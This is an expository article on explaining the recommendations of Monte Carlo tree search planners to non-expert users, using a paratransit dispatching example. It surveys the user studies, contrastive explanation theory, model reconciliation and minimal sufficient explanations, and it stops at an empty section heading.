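# Explaining the choices of search-based planners to people who do not know how they search

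## What does a search-based planner do, and what does its user see?

A search-based planner is a program that recommends an action by simulating what could happen after each available action and comparing the results. The best-known method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), dates from 2006 and became known for playing the board game Go. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) lists emergency response, public transit and supply chains among the current uses of MCTS. The people who act on the planner's recommendations in these settings tend to be experts in their own work who know nothing about probabilistic search. Explainable search, a young branch of research on explainable AI, aims to give them reasons they can understand and check.

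A paratransit dispatcher is one such person. Paratransit is the curb-to-curb service that public agencies run for passengers who cannot use ordinary bus routes, often because of a disability. A passenger phones for a ride while three vehicles are on the road, and the planner recommends Blue even though Red is the nearest. Any dispatcher would ask why the planner didn't choose the closer vehicle. An and colleagues build their work around that question and a case much like this one.

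If there is a good reason not to send the nearest vehicle, it probably involves passengers who have not called yet, because sending that vehicle can use up slack in its route that the next caller will need. In *An Online Approach to Solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem*, Wilbur, Kadir and colleagues (2022) built an MCTS planner from six months of trip requests to the transit agency in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which handles about 200 paratransit requests a day. On 15 recorded days held out for testing, the planner served a median of 87.0% of requests with three vehicles, compared with 81.7% for a method that optimised only the requests already in hand. With four vehicles the figures were 97.6% and 96.2%, and with five both methods served every request on the median day. A surprising recommendation can therefore be worth following, mainly when vehicles are scarce.

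### The task as a Markov decision process

To plan for callers who have not phoned yet, the program needs a model of the task. The usual form is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- **States.** A state holds everything that matters at the moment of decision. For the dispatcher that means the new request, the requests each vehicle already has, the vehicles' positions and their current routes.
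- **Actions.** An action gives the new passenger to a vehicle and changes the routes to fit. "Blue", "Green" and "Red" are short names for three such actions.
- **Transition probabilities.** T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The vehicles drive on, and another request comes in from somewhere.
- **Rewards.** A reward is a number that says how good a step was. Wilbur and colleagues give 1 for a request that fits into the routes and 0 for one that the service has to refuse. An and colleagues use a weighted sum of the share of requests served and the punctuality of pick-ups and drop-offs.

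Some actions are not allowed, whatever their reward. A vehicle cannot carry more people than it has seats, and the Chattanooga service's time windows, 15 minutes on either side, are hard rules.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. For instance, Wilbur and colleagues track the drop-off times of passengers already on board, because a change of route could make those passengers late.

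A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected reward. For a small task, a computer can work out the whole policy in advance. The Chattanooga task is large because Wilbur and colleagues let vehicles swap passengers they have not yet picked up, which gives a typical state something like 10²² actions. A policy from last month may also be a poor fit for this morning's roadworks. MCTS plans only for the current state, so each new request starts a new search from the vehicles' current positions. Even so, the Chattanooga planner first uses a rule of thumb to cut the candidate actions down to ten, and searches only those. An and colleagues simplify the task by forbidding swaps, which leaves at most one action per vehicle.

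### How the tree grows

The search keeps its results in a tree. The root is the current state, each branch is an action, and the nodes further down are states that later actions and chance events could lead to. Every node stores a visit count and a total score. A node's value estimate is its average score, the total divided by the count.

*A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) divides each pass of the algorithm into four steps. In selection, the program starts at the root and picks an action, say Green, draws a next request from its model of demand, picks a vehicle for that request too, and continues down the tree until it reaches a state with an untried action. Expansion then adds the result of an untried action to the tree as a new node. In simulation, the program plays out the rest of the day from that node using a quick fixed rule, the default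 policy. The simplest default policy picks actions at random; the one in the Chattanooga planner gives each later request to whichever vehicle looks best at that moment. Finally, the program scores the outcome and passes the score back up the path, adding one to each node's visit count and the score to its total.

Browne and colleagues note that authors use the word "simulation" differently. Most mean only the third step, while others mean the whole pass. The wider sense suits explanation better because a whole pass amounts to one sampled future with a result at the end.

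The selection step determines how the simulations spread over the tree. The most popular rule, called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees), picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·√(ln N / n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through a, and Q(a) is their average score. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the state where the program is choosing, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a positive constant that the designer sets. The first term favours actions that have scored well. The second is a bonus for actions with few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries a and grows slowly while the search tries other actions. An action with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action at least once.

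The rule comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide coins between finding out which machine is best and playing the one that looks best so far. Kocsis and Szepesvári applied it to tree search in 2006. They proved, as Browne and colleagues recount, that the probability of a wrong choice at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit, though a dispatcher only has time for a limited number.

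An invented example makes the rule concrete. Suppose the planner has run 1,000 simulations for the new passenger, and each scored 1 if all booked passengers arrived on time and 0 otherwise. The designer has set c to 0.5. The results at the root, with visits to the nearest ten, are these:

| Vehicle | Visits n(a) | Average score Q(a) | Bonus | Selection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 700 | 0.62 | 0.050 | 0.670 |
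| Green | 250 | 0.58 | 0.083 | 0.663 |
| Red | 50 | 0.49 | 0.186 | 0.676 |

For Red, ln 1,000 is about 6.91. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives 0.372, and half of that is the bonus of 0.186. Red has the worst average but the highest selection score, so it gets the next simulation. If somebody arrives late in that simulation, Red's score drops to about 0.664 and Blue is simulated next. If everybody is on time, Red's score rises to about 0.684 and Red is simulated again. The rule always simulates the action with the highest score, so the three scores stay close together even though the visit counts are far apart.

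### From the tree to a recommendation

The planner would simulate Red next, but it recommends Blue for the passenger, because the selection score only guides the search. When the time or simulation budget runs out, the planner uses a different rule to choose its recommendation. Two rules are common, and both choose Blue here. One takes the action with the most visits ("robust child" in the literature), and the other takes the action with the highest average ("max child").

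The two rules usually agree, but not always. If an action looks good early on and deeper search then finds problems with it, its average falls but its visit count doesn't, because visit counts never go down. A rarely tried action can also have a high average because of a few lucky simulations. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, give an example from a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe. After 24,465 simulations, their program played a move with 4,922 visits and an estimated win probability of 54.04%. Another move had an estimate 0.02% higher but fewer visits.

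A gap of that size hardly matters, but others seem to. Browne and colleagues report that the designers of the Go program Erica made it keep searching whenever the most visited move did not also have the highest average, and its winning rate against the program GNU Go rose from 47% to 55%. The survey lists this combined rule as a third option. The fourth is to choose the action with the highest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that penalizes actions with few visits.

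Anyone who explains a recommendation needs to know which rule the planner uses. "Blue had the best average" is the reason for the recommendation if the planner chooses by average, but only a coincidence if it uses the other rule. The Chattanooga planner draws 25 different sequences of future requests, grows a separate tree for each, and recommends the action with the highest average across the trees.

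### Two sources of chance

Behind Blue's 0.62 there are two kinds of chance, and mixing them up leads to bad judgements about the planner.

One source of uncertainty is the world itself, since nobody knows who will phone in the next hour, or from where. Even a planner with unlimited computing time would find futures in which Blue makes somebody late. The best available action can therefore turn out badly, and Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why users of such planners need explanations, in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. One late arrival after following the planner's advice is weak evidence that the advice was poor. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) warn about outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out.

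The other kind of chance comes from the search method. A thousand simulations are a sample, and another thousand would have given somewhat different averages. They would also have built a different tree, since early results steer later simulations. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, point out that two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem may end in different decisions. Their test games, Connect Four and Breakthrough, have no chance in their rules, so any chance there comes from the sampling. The dispatcher's planner could likewise choose Green if it ran again on exactly the same state, with no change on the road.

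Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty about how the day will go. (The later treatment of chance covers whether a gap like 0.62 to 0.58 could be sampling noise.) The Chattanooga planner uses 25 request sequences because a single sequence might represent future demand badly. When Wilbur and colleagues stopped the search after 30 seconds instead of letting it finish, the median service rate fell by 1.2% with three vehicles and did not change with four or five. This suggests that a shorter search makes little difference over a whole day, but it doesn't show how often an individual passenger would have been assigned to a different vehicle.

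The simulations include only the randomness that someone built into the model. In Chattanooga, the simulations drew the number of daily requests from a bell curve fitted to past data, and the requests themselves from past requests, with frequent trips more likely to be drawn. Travel times in the main experiments came from a fixed table that assumed free-flowing traffic, so none of the simulated futures would have included a delay from a burst water main on the bridge.

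### What the dispatcher sees

Very little of this appears on the dispatcher's screen. According to An and colleagues, a current dispatching interface typically shows a map with the vehicles and the passenger. The dispatcher can see from the map that Red is closer, which is the one fact that counts against the recommendation. The map does not show where the other vehicles are likely to be in an hour or who may want them by then.

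Lu and colleagues observe that in practice users may get only the final action, or low-level statistics such as visit counts and value estimates. They say, and the example supports them, that neither explains why the planner chose this action, why it passed over the others, or what would have followed from a different choice.

The split of visits among the options depends heavily on c, so Blue's 70% share of the simulations should not be read as 70% confidence in Blue. The constant from the original theory amounts to c = 2 in the notation above. With that value and the same three averages, the selection rule would have split the 1,000 simulations into roughly 460, 340 and 200, even though the vehicles, the passengers and the merits of the three options would be unchanged.

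An average of 0.62 means that everyone arrived on time in 62% of the simulations, which is easy to mistake for a 62% chance that everyone will. In some of those simulations the planner tried weak choices further down the tree to find out how weak they were, and in all of them it left the end of the day to the default policy. A planner or dispatcher who chooses carefully at each later step might well do better than 0.62. The average also doesn't show what went wrong in the other 38% of simulations, because one passenger two minutes late and five passengers an hour late both score 0. The dispatcher would like to know who is likely to be late, how late, and whether a phone call can fix the trouble.

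Raw averages can make a planner look foolish. In a position from the board game Gomoku, the program of Kowalski and colleagues played a move with an estimated win probability of 54.91%, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, the best of them 100%. With 4,671 simulations spread over 221 possible moves, many of those estimates must rest on only a few games. The program also used GRAVE, an enhancement that pools a move's results from different points in the simulated games, and these pooled scores tipped the choice toward the move it played. A player who compares only the two percentages sees neither the simulation counts nor the pooled scores. Kowalski and colleagues conclude more generally that a search tree yields relatively little information, most of it hard to present in readable form.

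An and colleagues showed people the whole search tree as one of the comparison conditions in a survey of 82 people, who rated explanations for five routing scenarios. Respondents found the drawing of the tree, with its states, actions and scores, less understandable and less satisfying than the plain map. About 60% of them had at least a basic knowledge of MCTS, and seeing more examples did not noticeably improve their grasp of the drawing. The team recruited through mailing lists and an institute's Slack channel, so most respondents were not dispatchers. Working dispatchers would presumably know less about search, and there is little reason to expect them to rate the tree more highly.

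Baier and Kaisers write in *Explainable Search* that trees with thousands of nodes are hard to debug even for the algorithm's designer, and that end users cannot make sense of them in real time. The Chattanooga planner would show its dispatcher 25 such trees. If the vehicle the dispatcher had in mind was not among the ten candidates, it would not appear in any of them.

### Explaining a sequence rather than a prediction

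Many other techniques in explainable AI were developed for classifiers rather than planners. A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. A common way to explain the label is feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to it. In the dispatcher's case, feature attribution might show that the choice of Blue depended mostly on Blue's position and the requested pick-up time.

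Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that feature attribution may reveal which inputs influenced the choice of an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the system expects to handle the consequences. Baier and Kaisers had earlier made the same complaint in *Explainable Search*, using two imaginary cases. In one, a chess tutor highlights the upper left corner of the board as the most relevant part of the position. In the other, a search-and-rescue robot reports that moving left gives an 11% higher probability of clearing the first floor within ten minutes. Both statements could be accurate, but the human would still want to know why, and what exactly could happen next.

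The present action is hard to explain because its value depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Giving the passenger to Blue is a good move only if the later requests then go to the right vehicles, and which vehicles are right depends on who calls. *Explainable Search* (Winands, 2023) points out that search techniques generate plans that take contingencies into account, whereas most explanation research has dealt with single decisions. The dispatcher's real reason might be that "Red will pass the clinic at four, when several patients usually ask to go home, and with this passenger on board it would get there late." Only Red's route is a feature of the present state, and the rest of the reason concerns a likely event and a later choice.

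Baier and colleagues identify two further problems that arise because time passes between a decision and its result. First, events can occur that the model did not contain, and an explanation written in terms of the model cannot describe them. Second, the planner can change its plan. A classifier labels an image once, but the dispatcher's planner searches again at every new request, and in the Chattanooga version it may move passengers who are still waiting from one vehicle to another. The passenger assigned to Blue at ten o'clock may be reassigned to Green by five past. Both recommendations may have been right when the planner made them, but the dispatcher has just told the passenger to look out for the blue van and now needs to know what changed.

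## What do people ask about a plan?

A dispatcher who wants to know why the passenger has moved from Blue to Green is asking a question that researchers wrote down early on. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, listed six questions that a planner ought to be able to answer, and the fifth is "Why do I need to replan at this point?" Research on explainable planning took the list as a starting point. Here are the six, with a version of each from the dispatcher's desk:

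| Question | The dispatcher's version | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did you do that? | Why Blue? | The later step that this action makes possible, or a comparison with what the user expected |
| Why didn't you do something else? | Why not Red? | A flaw in the plan that uses Red, or evidence that it is no better |
| Why is your way more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | Why would Blue make fewer people late than Red? | A comparison of both plans on the measure the user named |
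| Why can't you do that? | Why can nobody fetch this passenger before noon? | An argument that no plan could do it |
| Why do I need to replan now? | Why has the passenger moved to Green? | Something the old plan relied on that no longer holds |
| Why do I not need to replan? | Blue is running late, so why keep the plan? | A reason why the delay does no harm |

Some of these answers are easy to get wrong. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of nearly every action in a plan, and Fox and colleagues reject it as obvious. In their view, people who ask for an explanation believe that the system has some knowledge they lack, and they want that knowledge. In one example, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the load would be too heavy to reconfigure the network during the evening peak. An engineer who looked only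 at the afternoon would not see the reason for the change.

Fox and colleagues mostly considered planners that make the same choice every time they face the same problem. They note that planning under uncertainty raises further questions, as does "anytime" planning, in which the program can stop whenever somebody needs an answer. For instance, a user might ask whether ten more minutes of computing would give a significantly better plan. MCTS fits both descriptions. It also makes the replanning question harder to answer, because a new caller or a fresh set of simulations can move the passenger to Green even though nothing has gone wrong with Blue.

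### Fact and foil

Fox and colleagues observe that when people ask "Why did you do that?" about a plan short enough to take in at a glance, they usually mean "I would have done something else." Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that everyday explanation is contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil."

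Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner may wonder why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected the door to stay shut, but a poor one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for that too. "Why Blue?" is ambiguous in the same way. "Blue has a free seat" would satisfy a dispatcher who feared that the service would have to refuse the passenger, but not one who expected Red, if Red also has a free seat.

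Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Miller (2021) illustrates the rule in *Contrastive explanation* with a program that labels a picture as a crow. The bird's colouring explains why the program chose "crow" over "magpie". The beak and feathers also helped to produce the label, but they don't explain that choice, because magpies have them too. The explainer can leave out every cause that the two cases share, and doesn't need to know them all. The foil, Q, also shows what the questioner expected, and therefore what they don't understand.

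Even then there may be many differences to choose from, and Miller's survey found that everyday explanation is also selective. One psychologist diagrammed a fatal car accident from a story of a few paragraphs, and the diagram has over 20 events and 30 causes. People asked to explain such an accident name only one or two causes. They tend to pick something abnormal. For example, people say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and don't usually mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. Likewise, a dispatcher would rather hear that the clinic is closing early today than that vehicles need fuel. Selecting causes keeps explanations short, but Miller describes the selection as biased, so an answer can feel right and still omit a cause that mattered.

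Not everyone agrees that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people typically ask plain why-questions out of curiosity, to learn how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something surprises them. A trainee who asks "Why Blue?" may want to know how the planner works, in which case a comparison with Red would not answer the question.

A question can also contrast two decisions the planner actually made, as in "Why Blue today, when you sent Red last Tuesday?" Miller calls this a bi-factual question and knew of no earlier work in explainable AI that addressed it. Clinicians in one intensive care study, however, had wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms and possibly different diagnoses. With MCTS, the random draws in the search may be the only difference between the two days.

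### How often do people ask "why"?

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) tested whether people question plans in this way. They recruited 15 people online, none with a background in planning, and showed them three animated plans. In the first, a family of five crosses a river by boat under certain restrictions. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and in the third, a robot puts objects into position on a grid. The participants rewatched each video and wrote down their questions until they had no new ones. They could ask anything about the first video, but only about decisions or actions in the other two.

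The 15 people wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions, 6 were what-questions and 5 were how-questions. Krarup and colleagues counted 151 of them, or 89.9%, as contrastive questions about the plan, and sorted these into seven types:

| The user asks why... | Number |
| --- | --- |
| the plan contains an action, rather than leaving it out | 75 |
| the plan contains one action rather than another that the user expected | 35 |
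| the plan leaves out an action, rather than containing it | 17 |
| one action comes before another, rather than after it | 10 |
| an action comes at a certain time, rather than earlier or later | 6 |
| an action falls outside a certain period, rather than only within it | 6 |
| an action does not fall within a certain period | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

The 89.9% figure depends on how the researchers treated questions with no stated foil. If someone asked why an action was in the plan and named no alternative, they took the foil to be the plan without that action. This assumes the theory that all why-questions are contrastive, so the count is not independent evidence for it. Only 35 of the 168 questions, about a fifth, suggested a specific alternative to the action in the plan. For example, one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman,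 who the participant thought should have picked up the daughter. "Why Blue rather than Red?" is also of this type. There is stronger evidence that people prefer to ask "why", since 65 of the 67 questions about the first video were why-questions, and participants were not told what to ask about for that video.

Two studies of StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, found something very different. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, put 20 students who knew the game into pairs and showed each pair a 16-minute recording. They told the students that one player was an AI with some flaws, although both were human professionals. The students asked each other 202 questions while trying to make sense of the supposed AI. Of these, 148 (73%) were what-questions, such as "Is the human building any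 new stuff now?" Only 21 (10%) asked why a player had or hadn't done something.

Two pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the totals largely reflect what a few people asked. One of those pairs asked 13 of the 21 why-questions, and half the pairs asked none. Surprise seems to have prompted many of the why-questions, since about half came after a student saw something unexpected or failed to see something expected. One student noticed a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked, "Why didn't they send the big army they had?" Pairs who thought the player was following a standard approach had no such questions.

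Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied what experts choose to explain. For *How the Experts Do It*, they analysed ten tournament games with commentary by 16 "shoutcasters" (esports commentators) and sorted 1,024 explanations by the question each one answered, sometimes giving an explanation more than one label. Of these explanations, 595 described what was happening, 376 described what could happen, 27 explained why a player had done something, and 6 explained why a player hadn't done something.

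Dodge and colleagues offer two reasons for the low numbers. The audience probably knew the game well and was seldom surprised. The commentators were also short of time, and a why-answer takes longer because it has to connect an earlier moment with a later one. The researchers also put some reasons under other labels. When one commentator remarked that a player facing four enemy units needed more fighters, which meant fewer workers, they labelled the remark as advice on how to play, while noting that it also explains why the player wasn't making more workers.

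Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from their conditions. Krarup and colleagues described small, simple worlds in detail and let people replay them at their own pace, so there was little left to ask except why. The StarCraft students were following a large map on which players could make several hundred actions a minute, and the students often didn't know what was going on. Experience with a system may also change the questions. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers introduced a planner to automate drilling, users at first asked mostly about the model as a whole, then asked about the reasons for particular actions once they trusted it.

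None of these people was a dispatcher or had to act on a plan. A dispatcher's map shows only a few vehicles, but it keeps changing, and there is a passenger on the phone. A dispatcher would probably ask what-questions first, such as who is already on board Blue and when it is due at its next stop, and ask why only when a recommendation is surprising. If so, explaining every assignment in full would mostly answer questions that dispatchers don't have.

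### Four meanings of "Why not Red?"

When a user asks only "Why Blue?", a program has to guess the foil, which is the alternative the user has in mind, or ask for it. Baier, Keane and colleagues list several ways to guess in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 seminar. The foil is often a small change to what the planner chose, such as leaving the door closed. In a narrow task, a list of common foils from user studies might cover most cases. A program could also learn from earlier requests, or group similar actions so that a question about changing lanes to the right suggests a change to the left. In dispatching, the nearest vehicle is an obvious first guess.

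But a dispatcher who says "Why not Red?" has named the foil, and the words still don't settle what kind of answer would help.

The planner may not have sent Red because doing so would break a rule. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) gives the example of a user who asks a taxi-scheduling system why one taxi can't pick up four people. The system could reply that a taxi holds only two passengers at a time, and also mention a new city ordinance. Fox and colleagues consider such an answer straightforward when the action is impossible in the present state, as when Red is full. It is much harder when Red could take the passenger now but would then miss somebody else's time window, whatever route it took. The planner may have to search every continuation to establish that, and they say that turning such a search into a short, clear argument is extremely challenging.

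Red may also be allowed but do worse. In the invented example, everyone arrived on time in 62% of Blue's simulations and 49% of Red's. Fox and colleagues warn that a difference in the planner's internal scores explains nothing until somebody translates it into terms that matter to the user. The comparison also needs a measure that the dispatcher and the planner share. If the dispatcher cares about how long this passenger will wait, and the planner's reward is based on everyone's punctuality, Red can be better on the first measure and Blue on the second. The useful answer is then that the dispatcher and the planner are using different measures.

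Third, the dispatcher may not know that the clinic on Red's route is closing early, so several patients will want to go home at four. A comparison of scores would be accurate but leave the dispatcher puzzled, while one sentence about the clinic would answer the question. The meanings can overlap, as in the taxi example, where the ordinance is both a rule and a piece of news.

Finally, the planner may have hardly explored Red, which got only 50 of the 1,000 simulations in the invented example. Answering "Red is worse" would then report a comparison that the planner barely made. Baier and Kaisers describe a chess student who asks why a program suggests such a timid move when the player could capture the queen. The program's chess knowledge may have marked the capture as so obviously bad that the search skipped it, leaving no line of play in the tree to show the student. An honest reply would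 first admit that the program didn't search the capture. The program can then search it properly, and may find that the student was right.

### Correcting the user's model, or the planner's

The case of the missing fact has the most developed theory. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from two models of the same task: M_R, which the planner uses, and M_H, which is in the user's head. The two can disagree about the starting state, the goal, or what an action requires, does or costs. Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π in model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost that any plan can achieve in that model. The planner's plan π* needs explaining when

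C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)

The plan π* is the best one in the planner's model, but another plan seems better in the user's model. An explanation is a set of changes that bring the user's model closer to the planner's. It is complete if π* is the best plan in the changed model.

One example is a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block from one place to another. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this expects it to pick up the block, move and put the block down, and wonders why the plan includes tucking the arm. It is enough to tell the user that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the user's model includes this, no plan without the tuck will work, and the robot's plan is the best available.

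The method finds the smallest complete explanation by searching through possible versions of the user's model, changing one item at a time, until it finds one in which the plan is best. This explanation is short, but it may stop working when the user learns more. Fetch's user still doesn't know that the torso must be down, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If the user later learns only that the torso must be down, the plan will look broken again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the models can invalidate it in this way. Monotonic explanations generally need more detail. Explaining every difference would also prevent the problem, but it would include a great deal that the user doesn't need to know.

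This method mostly suits a dispatcher who hasn't heard about the clinic, because the planner gives only the one fact that makes Blue the sensible choice. But it rests on strong assumptions. The planner must know what the user believes, and the user must be able to work out the best plan from a corrected model as well as the planner can. A dispatcher may know all about the clinic and still be unable to simulate a thousand afternoons in their head. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats this as a separate problem, "inference reconciliation", in which the user needs help with the reasoning. One well-known approach is to trace a chain of causes from the puzzling action to the goal.

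The method also assumes that the plan is optimal in the planner's own model, which MCTS with a limited number of simulations can't guarantee. If Blue isn't the best choice in that model, no set of corrections is sure to make it look best, and giving the user the entire model would only show that they were right to question the choice.

Baier and Kaisers object that this approach assumes the planner's plan is optimal, which reduces explanation to correcting the user's misconceptions. In the tasks where people use search, neither the user nor the planner knows everything. A chess grandmaster may have good reasons to disagree with a program's analysis, and the supervisor of a rescue robot receives sensor readings and mission updates that the robot doesn't. They therefore want explanation to be a "two-way street", in which the user's knowledge can change the planner's decision.

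Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the user might respond by correcting the robot's model, but their algorithms only change the user's model. Krarup and colleagues go further towards meeting the objection. They don't assume that the planner knows the user's model, that its own model is correct, or that no plan exists just because it failed to find one. In their method, the planner plans again under a constraint taken from the user's question, and the user compares the results. If the user's version is better, they say, the system should acknowledge it. The user is free to reject the planner's plan at the end.

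The difference matters most when the user knows something that is missing from the planner's model. Suppose the dispatcher has just heard that a water main burst on the bridge Blue has to cross, and the model leaves out such delays. By asking "Why not Red?", the dispatcher is then correcting the plan, and might abandon the better choice after hearing a persuasive account of Blue's advantages.

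## What must an explanation contain to be adequate?

A bad explanation can persuade a dispatcher as easily as a good one, so the dispatcher's agreement is a poor test of quality. Researchers have proposed many other tests but have not agreed on one list. At the 2024 seminar that Baier and colleagues reported on, the planning researchers grouped their criteria under understanding, trust, satisfaction and formal guarantees. The group from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, put more weight on properties that a computer can check, such as faithfulness and robustness.

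Seven criteria cover most of the ground. A criterion is only worth having if some explanation could fail it, so each one here comes with a test from the dispatcher's desk:

| Criterion | What it demands | A test that an explanation could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | The stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision | Take the stated reason out of the planner's model and search again. If Blue's lead doesn't shrink, the reason wasn't the real one |
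| Sufficiency | The reasons are enough to establish that the chosen action beats the alternatives | Assume the worst about everything left out, and see whether Blue still wins |
| Brevity | The answer contains nothing it could do without | Delete a reason. If the rest still suffice, the answer was too long |
| Relevance | The answer fits the question | Check each reason against Red. "Blue has a free seat" fails if Red has one too |
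| Intelligibility | The answer uses terms from the user's own work | Ask the dispatcher to explain the choice to a colleague |
| Disclosure of uncertainty | The user learns how far the result could be off | Repeat the search 20 times. If Green wins eight times and the dispatcher had no warning, the explanation fails |
| Usefulness | The user accepts good plans and overrules bad ones | Give dispatchers a mixture of sound and faulty recommendations, with and without explanations, and count the mistakes |

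An explanation is faithful if it gives the planner's actual reasons, even when those reasons are wrong about the world. Suppose the planner chose Blue because it could arrive in nine minutes over the bridge that the burst water main has closed. A faithful explanation lets the dispatcher see the mistake and send another vehicle, while a more agreeable but unfaithful one would hide it. One way to test whether a reason is faithful is to remove it and search again. Because MCTS results vary from run to run, Blue's lead has to shrink across many repeated searches before anyone can attribute the change to the missing reason.

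The test for intelligibility, "teach-back", comes from the seminar's planning group. The group thought that people who understand an explanation should be able to pass it on, apply it to a similar problem and notice when it would no longer hold. A dispatcher who can only repeat "Blue scored 0.62" would fail this test.

To avoid such answers, Baier and Kaisers describe a search's results in terms of scenarios that players already care about, such as the loss of a particular piece. Their program calculates the share of simulations in which each scenario occurred. A dispatcher's version might count the simulations in which a clinic patient waits more than half an hour. But someone has to list the scenarios beforehand, and an explanation can't include a reason that isn't on the list.

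A programmer can check whether an explanation is faithful, sufficient and brief without involving users. Whether it is intelligible and useful depends on the people who receive it. Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions are a separate subject.

### The smallest set of reasons that proves the point

The strictest formal standard is the "minimal sufficient explanation" that Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) define in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. An explanation is sufficient if its reasons alone prove that the recommended action is the best one, and minimal if no smaller set of reasons would prove this. Khan and colleagues tried the standard on a planner that advises computer science students on which courses to take, and on one that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. The explanations for the handwashing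 planner are meant for the caregiver.

Khan and colleagues split the value of a policy into separate contributions. They use a factored MDP, which describes each state by a set of variables, such as the term number and the courses passed. The occupancy frequency of a state s, written λ(s), is the expected number of times the policy will visit s, starting from the present state. If the designer discounts the future, later visits count for less. The value of the policy is the sum, over all states, of λ(s) times the reward in s.

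A list of all states would be useless as an explanation, since the course planner has 117.4 million of them. But the reward usually depends on only a few features. Khan and colleagues therefore lump together all states that earn the same reward for the same feature, for instance all states in which the student has met a certain degree requirement. Each lump gives one possible reason, with the contribution

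tᵢ = λᵢ · rᵢ

where λᵢ is how often the plan is expected to reach those states and rᵢ is the reward there. Now suppose an explanation includes the first k reasons out of n. Its guaranteed value is

V(k) = (t₁ + … + tₖ) + (λₖ₊₁ · mₖ₊₁ + … + λₙ · mₙ)

Here mᵢ is the lowest reward that the feature behind reason i can bring. Each omitted reason keeps its frequency but gets this reward. The explanation is sufficient if V(k) is greater than the value of every alternative action, assuming the planner also acts optimally after that action.

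Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy. Including an omitted reason raises the guaranteed value by tᵢ − λᵢ · mᵢ. The program sorts the reasons by this gain, largest first, and adds them one at a time until the guaranteed value exceeds the best alternative's value. At each step, no other set of the same size has a higher guaranteed value, so no smaller set would be sufficient.

Suppose that, in the dispatcher's case, Blue's plan is worth 10 points over the afternoon. Of these, 6 come from getting the clinic patients home on time, 3 from fitting in later callers, and 1 from sparing passengers long detours. The worst value for each of these three parts is 0. The best alternative, Green, is worth 8.

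If the clinic patients are the only reason given, the guaranteed value is 6. That is less than 8, so a sceptical dispatcher could still suppose that Green is better. Adding the later callers raises the value to 9, which makes Blue better even if the detours turn out as badly as they can. The third reason is true and favours Blue, but the proof works without it. No other pair of reasons is enough, since 6 and 1 make 7, and 3 and 1 make 4.

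How many reasons the explanation needs depends on how much the alternative is worth. If Green were worth 5, the clinic patients alone would be enough, and if it were worth 9.5, the explanation would need all three reasons. The number also depends on the worst value each omitted reason could have. If bad detours could subtract 2 points instead of adding nothing, two reasons would guarantee only 9 − 2 = 7, and the dispatcher would have to hear about the detours too.

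Khan and colleagues prove that the explanation stays the same if the designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them. Doubling every number in the example gives 12 + 6 = 18 against 16, and the same two reasons suffice. Designers can therefore take a changed explanation as a sign that the model has changed in some other way.

In practice the explanations were short. The course planner had four possible reasons to draw on, and its explanations needed one in 134 starting states and two in the other 48. The handwashing planner had 19, and its explanations never needed more than six in 382 randomly chosen states. Explanations generally needed more reasons when the best two actions were close in value. For the course planner, the second-best action had on average 46% of the best action's value when one reason was enough, and 81% when two were needed.

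### What the students made of it

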